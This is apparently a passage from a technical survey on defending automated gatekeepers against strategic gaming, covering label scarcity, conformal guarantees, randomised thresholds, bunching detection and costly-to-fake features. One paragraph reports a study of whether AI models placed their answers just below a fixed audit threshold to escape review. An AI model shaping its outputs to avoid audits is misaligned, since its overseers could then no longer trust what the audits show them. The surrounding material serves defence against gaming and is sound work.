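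Submitters also take time to adapt. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) studies populations whose response depends on their current state as well as on the model, including groups that learn at different speeds. It gives conditions under which repeated retraining still converges. An operator that retrains soon after a change may see only the fastest group's adaptation.

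### Learning when labels are missing

The theory of retraining assumes that the operator can label whatever submitters send, but a deferral scheme provides labels mainly for the cases it defers. Researchers call the reverse case, in which only accepted cases get labels, apple tasting. A lender, for instance, learns whether a loan is repaid only if it grants the loan.

*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that missing labels can lead to more mistakes. If some rule in a known set is always right and the learner sees every label, the expected number of mistakes either stays below a fixed number or grows in proportion to the number of decisions, T. If the learner sees labels for only one of its two possible decisions, the expected number can also grow in proportion to √T, which is on the order of 1,000 mistakes in a million decisions.

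*Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023) considers submitters who can move their features by up to a distance δ. One of its methods learns only from submissions that are certain to be unaltered. If submitters never move further than they need to, anyone strictly above the threshold had no reason to move, so their features are genuine. The method's losses grow like √T, multiplied by roughly (1 − δ)⁻ᵈ, where d is the number of features. With δ = 0.5 and ten features, that factor is about 1,000.

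Their other method approves everyone for a while, which removes any reason to alter a submission, and then builds a rule from the results. Its losses grow faster, like d · T^(2/3), but without the large factor. An operator of a deferral scheme could instead send every submission to people for a week, so that nobody would gain by gaming the gatekeeper and every submission would get a label. This would take 10,000 reviews in the running example and show the operator what honest submissions look like, whereas random audits show how submitters respond to the gatekeeper.

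Keeping earlier versions of submissions also helps. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) compares learners that see each submission before and after it changes with learners that see only the altered version. If a submission has m possible alterations, the best limit on mistakes grows like log m for the first group and like m for the second. With 1,000 possible alterations, the two differ by about a hundredfold. An operator that stores every draft it receives gets part of this advantage, but it doesn't see what submitters change before their first attempt.

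### Guarantees that allow for gaming

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 99%. A gatekeeper could approve only those submissions for which "good" is the only answer in the set, but this alone would not keep selective risk below 1%. In the running example, up to 100 of the 10,000 sets could omit the right answer, and if all of those led to approvals, selective risk would be 1.4%.

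The usual guarantee also fails if submitters adapt. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) restores it by calibrating against a list of possible alterations. The guarantee holds if the list comes close to covering what submitters do and if altering a submission does not change the right answer. The first condition fails when submitters use a trick that is not on the list, and the second fails when an alteration really improves the submission.

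Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, ask what any such method can promise once retraining has settled. They use a number L, which limits how much the distribution of submissions shifts for each unit of change in the model. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee coverage in every possible case and still give useful answers. Below 1, the amount of data needed grows by about

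1 / (1 − L)².

That is four times as much at L = 0.5 and 100 times as much at L = 0.9. L is large when gaming is easy, because submitters then respond strongly to every change.

A fixed threshold can make L very large. In the earlier example with K = 1, a quarter of all submissions end up exactly at the threshold. If the operator raises it by 0.001, those submissions move with it, so the distribution shifts by at least 0.25 and L is at least 250. Real submitters aim less precisely, which lowers L, but the example shows that an ordinary threshold can be far from meeting the guarantee's conditions.

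### Other measures and what they cost

The operator can combine audits and retraining with measures that make gaming harder or easier to spot.

| Measure | What it hinders | Main cost | Who can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on resubmission | Trying until something passes | Honest corrections wait for a reviewer | Submitters who rehearse privately or open new accounts |
| Delayed or coarse feedback | Locating the threshold | Honest submitters lose speed and guidance | Submitters with a copy of the gatekeeper |
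| Random thresholds | Aiming for a guaranteed pass | Some good submissions go to reviewers by chance | Submitters who can try again for a better draw |
| Watching for bunching | Stopping just above the threshold | Extra audits of honest borderline cases | Submitters who aim higher |
| Features that are costly to fake | Altering the submission | Less accuracy when nobody games | Submitters who find a cheaper way to fake them |

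**The operator can limit resubmissions.** In the earlier example of 20 independent versions, a limit of three would reduce the chance of a bad submission getting through from 51% to 10%. At the bank whose loan officers re-entered data, a limit of one attempt would have stopped about 5,500 applications that failed at first and later passed, though some of the changes may have been honest corrections. To avoid rejecting those, the operator can send later versions to a person. It can also treat the number of attempts as a warning sign, because loans that took many attempts to reach the bank's cut-off defaulted more often.

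The operator can delay feedback or make it coarser so that submitters take longer to find the cut-off. If the bank had given one answer a day, the loan officer who found its cut-off in 13 minutes would have needed five days. The evidence for this measure is indirect, and simulations by Ghalme and colleagues showed how much secrecy can hurt creditworthy applicants. The operator can limit that harm by delaying only the gatekeeper's answer and still giving full reasons after human review.

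**Random thresholds.** *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) proves that the best random choice among classifiers is at least as accurate as the best fixed classifier, and can be more accurate because submitters don't know which one to game. Suppose approval is worth $100 to a submitter, the gatekeeper checks one of two features at random, and faking each feature costs $60. Faking one gives a 50% chance of passing, worth $50 on average, and faking both costs $120, so the submitter expects to lose money either way.

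This works only if the operator hides its choice. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) distinguishes systems where submitters know only the probabilities from those where they see the chosen classifier before responding. In the example, a submitter who knew which feature the gatekeeper would check could fake it and gain 0.4. As Braverman and Garg found, the operator may also be tempted to go back to a fixed rule once the gaming stops.

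If submitters stop adjusting their submissions as soon as they reach the threshold, unusually many scores will lie just above it. The operator can detect this bunching by fitting a smooth curve to the other scores and comparing the count it predicts with the actual count. Suppose a narrow band above the threshold normally contains 200 submissions, all good, and 300 bad submissions that were gamed land there too. The count rises to 500, and auditing 100 submissions from the band would find about 60 bad ones, compared with about 5 among 100 random approvals.

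Wang and colleagues tested whether answers bunched just below a fixed threshold when models faced audits above it. They found 3.7% more answers there than expected, and almost no excess when audits were random, but the difference could be due to chance. Random and targeted audits improved the models by about the same amount per audit. The share of answers that received targeted audits grew from 5% to 8.2% as the models changed.

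Bunching is also an unreliable sign of bad submissions. Honest submitters' scores bunch too if they alter good work to avoid the queue. If gamed submissions score like ordinary approved ones, as they did when average confidence stayed at 99.5%, there is no bunching. The operator should therefore add audits near the threshold and keep random ones elsewhere.

**Features that are hard to fake.** *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya that measured how hard different phone habits are to manipulate. An app recorded how participants used their phones, and the researchers paid randomly chosen people to change particular habits. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and the average length of calls was easier to manipulate than the variation in their length.

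The researchers then offered rewards to people whose phone use resembled, for example, a high earner's. When participants learned the decision rule, the performance of standard models fell by 23% on average, while that of a model that accounted for the measured costs fell by about 8%. In simulations, a standard model that was repeatedly retrained could perform poorly and sometimes never settled.

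A model that gives less weight to informative features that are easy to fake fits the original data less well. Audits can reduce this loss. Estornell and colleagues prove that without audits, an agency that wants truthful reports has to ignore self-reported features, while Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a good audit policy can make such features usable. For code, the operator could rely more on tests it runs itself than on tests the submitter wrote. It would also have to reassess how hard each feature is to fake when submitters get new tools, since a feature that takes a person days to fake may take an AI agent minutes.
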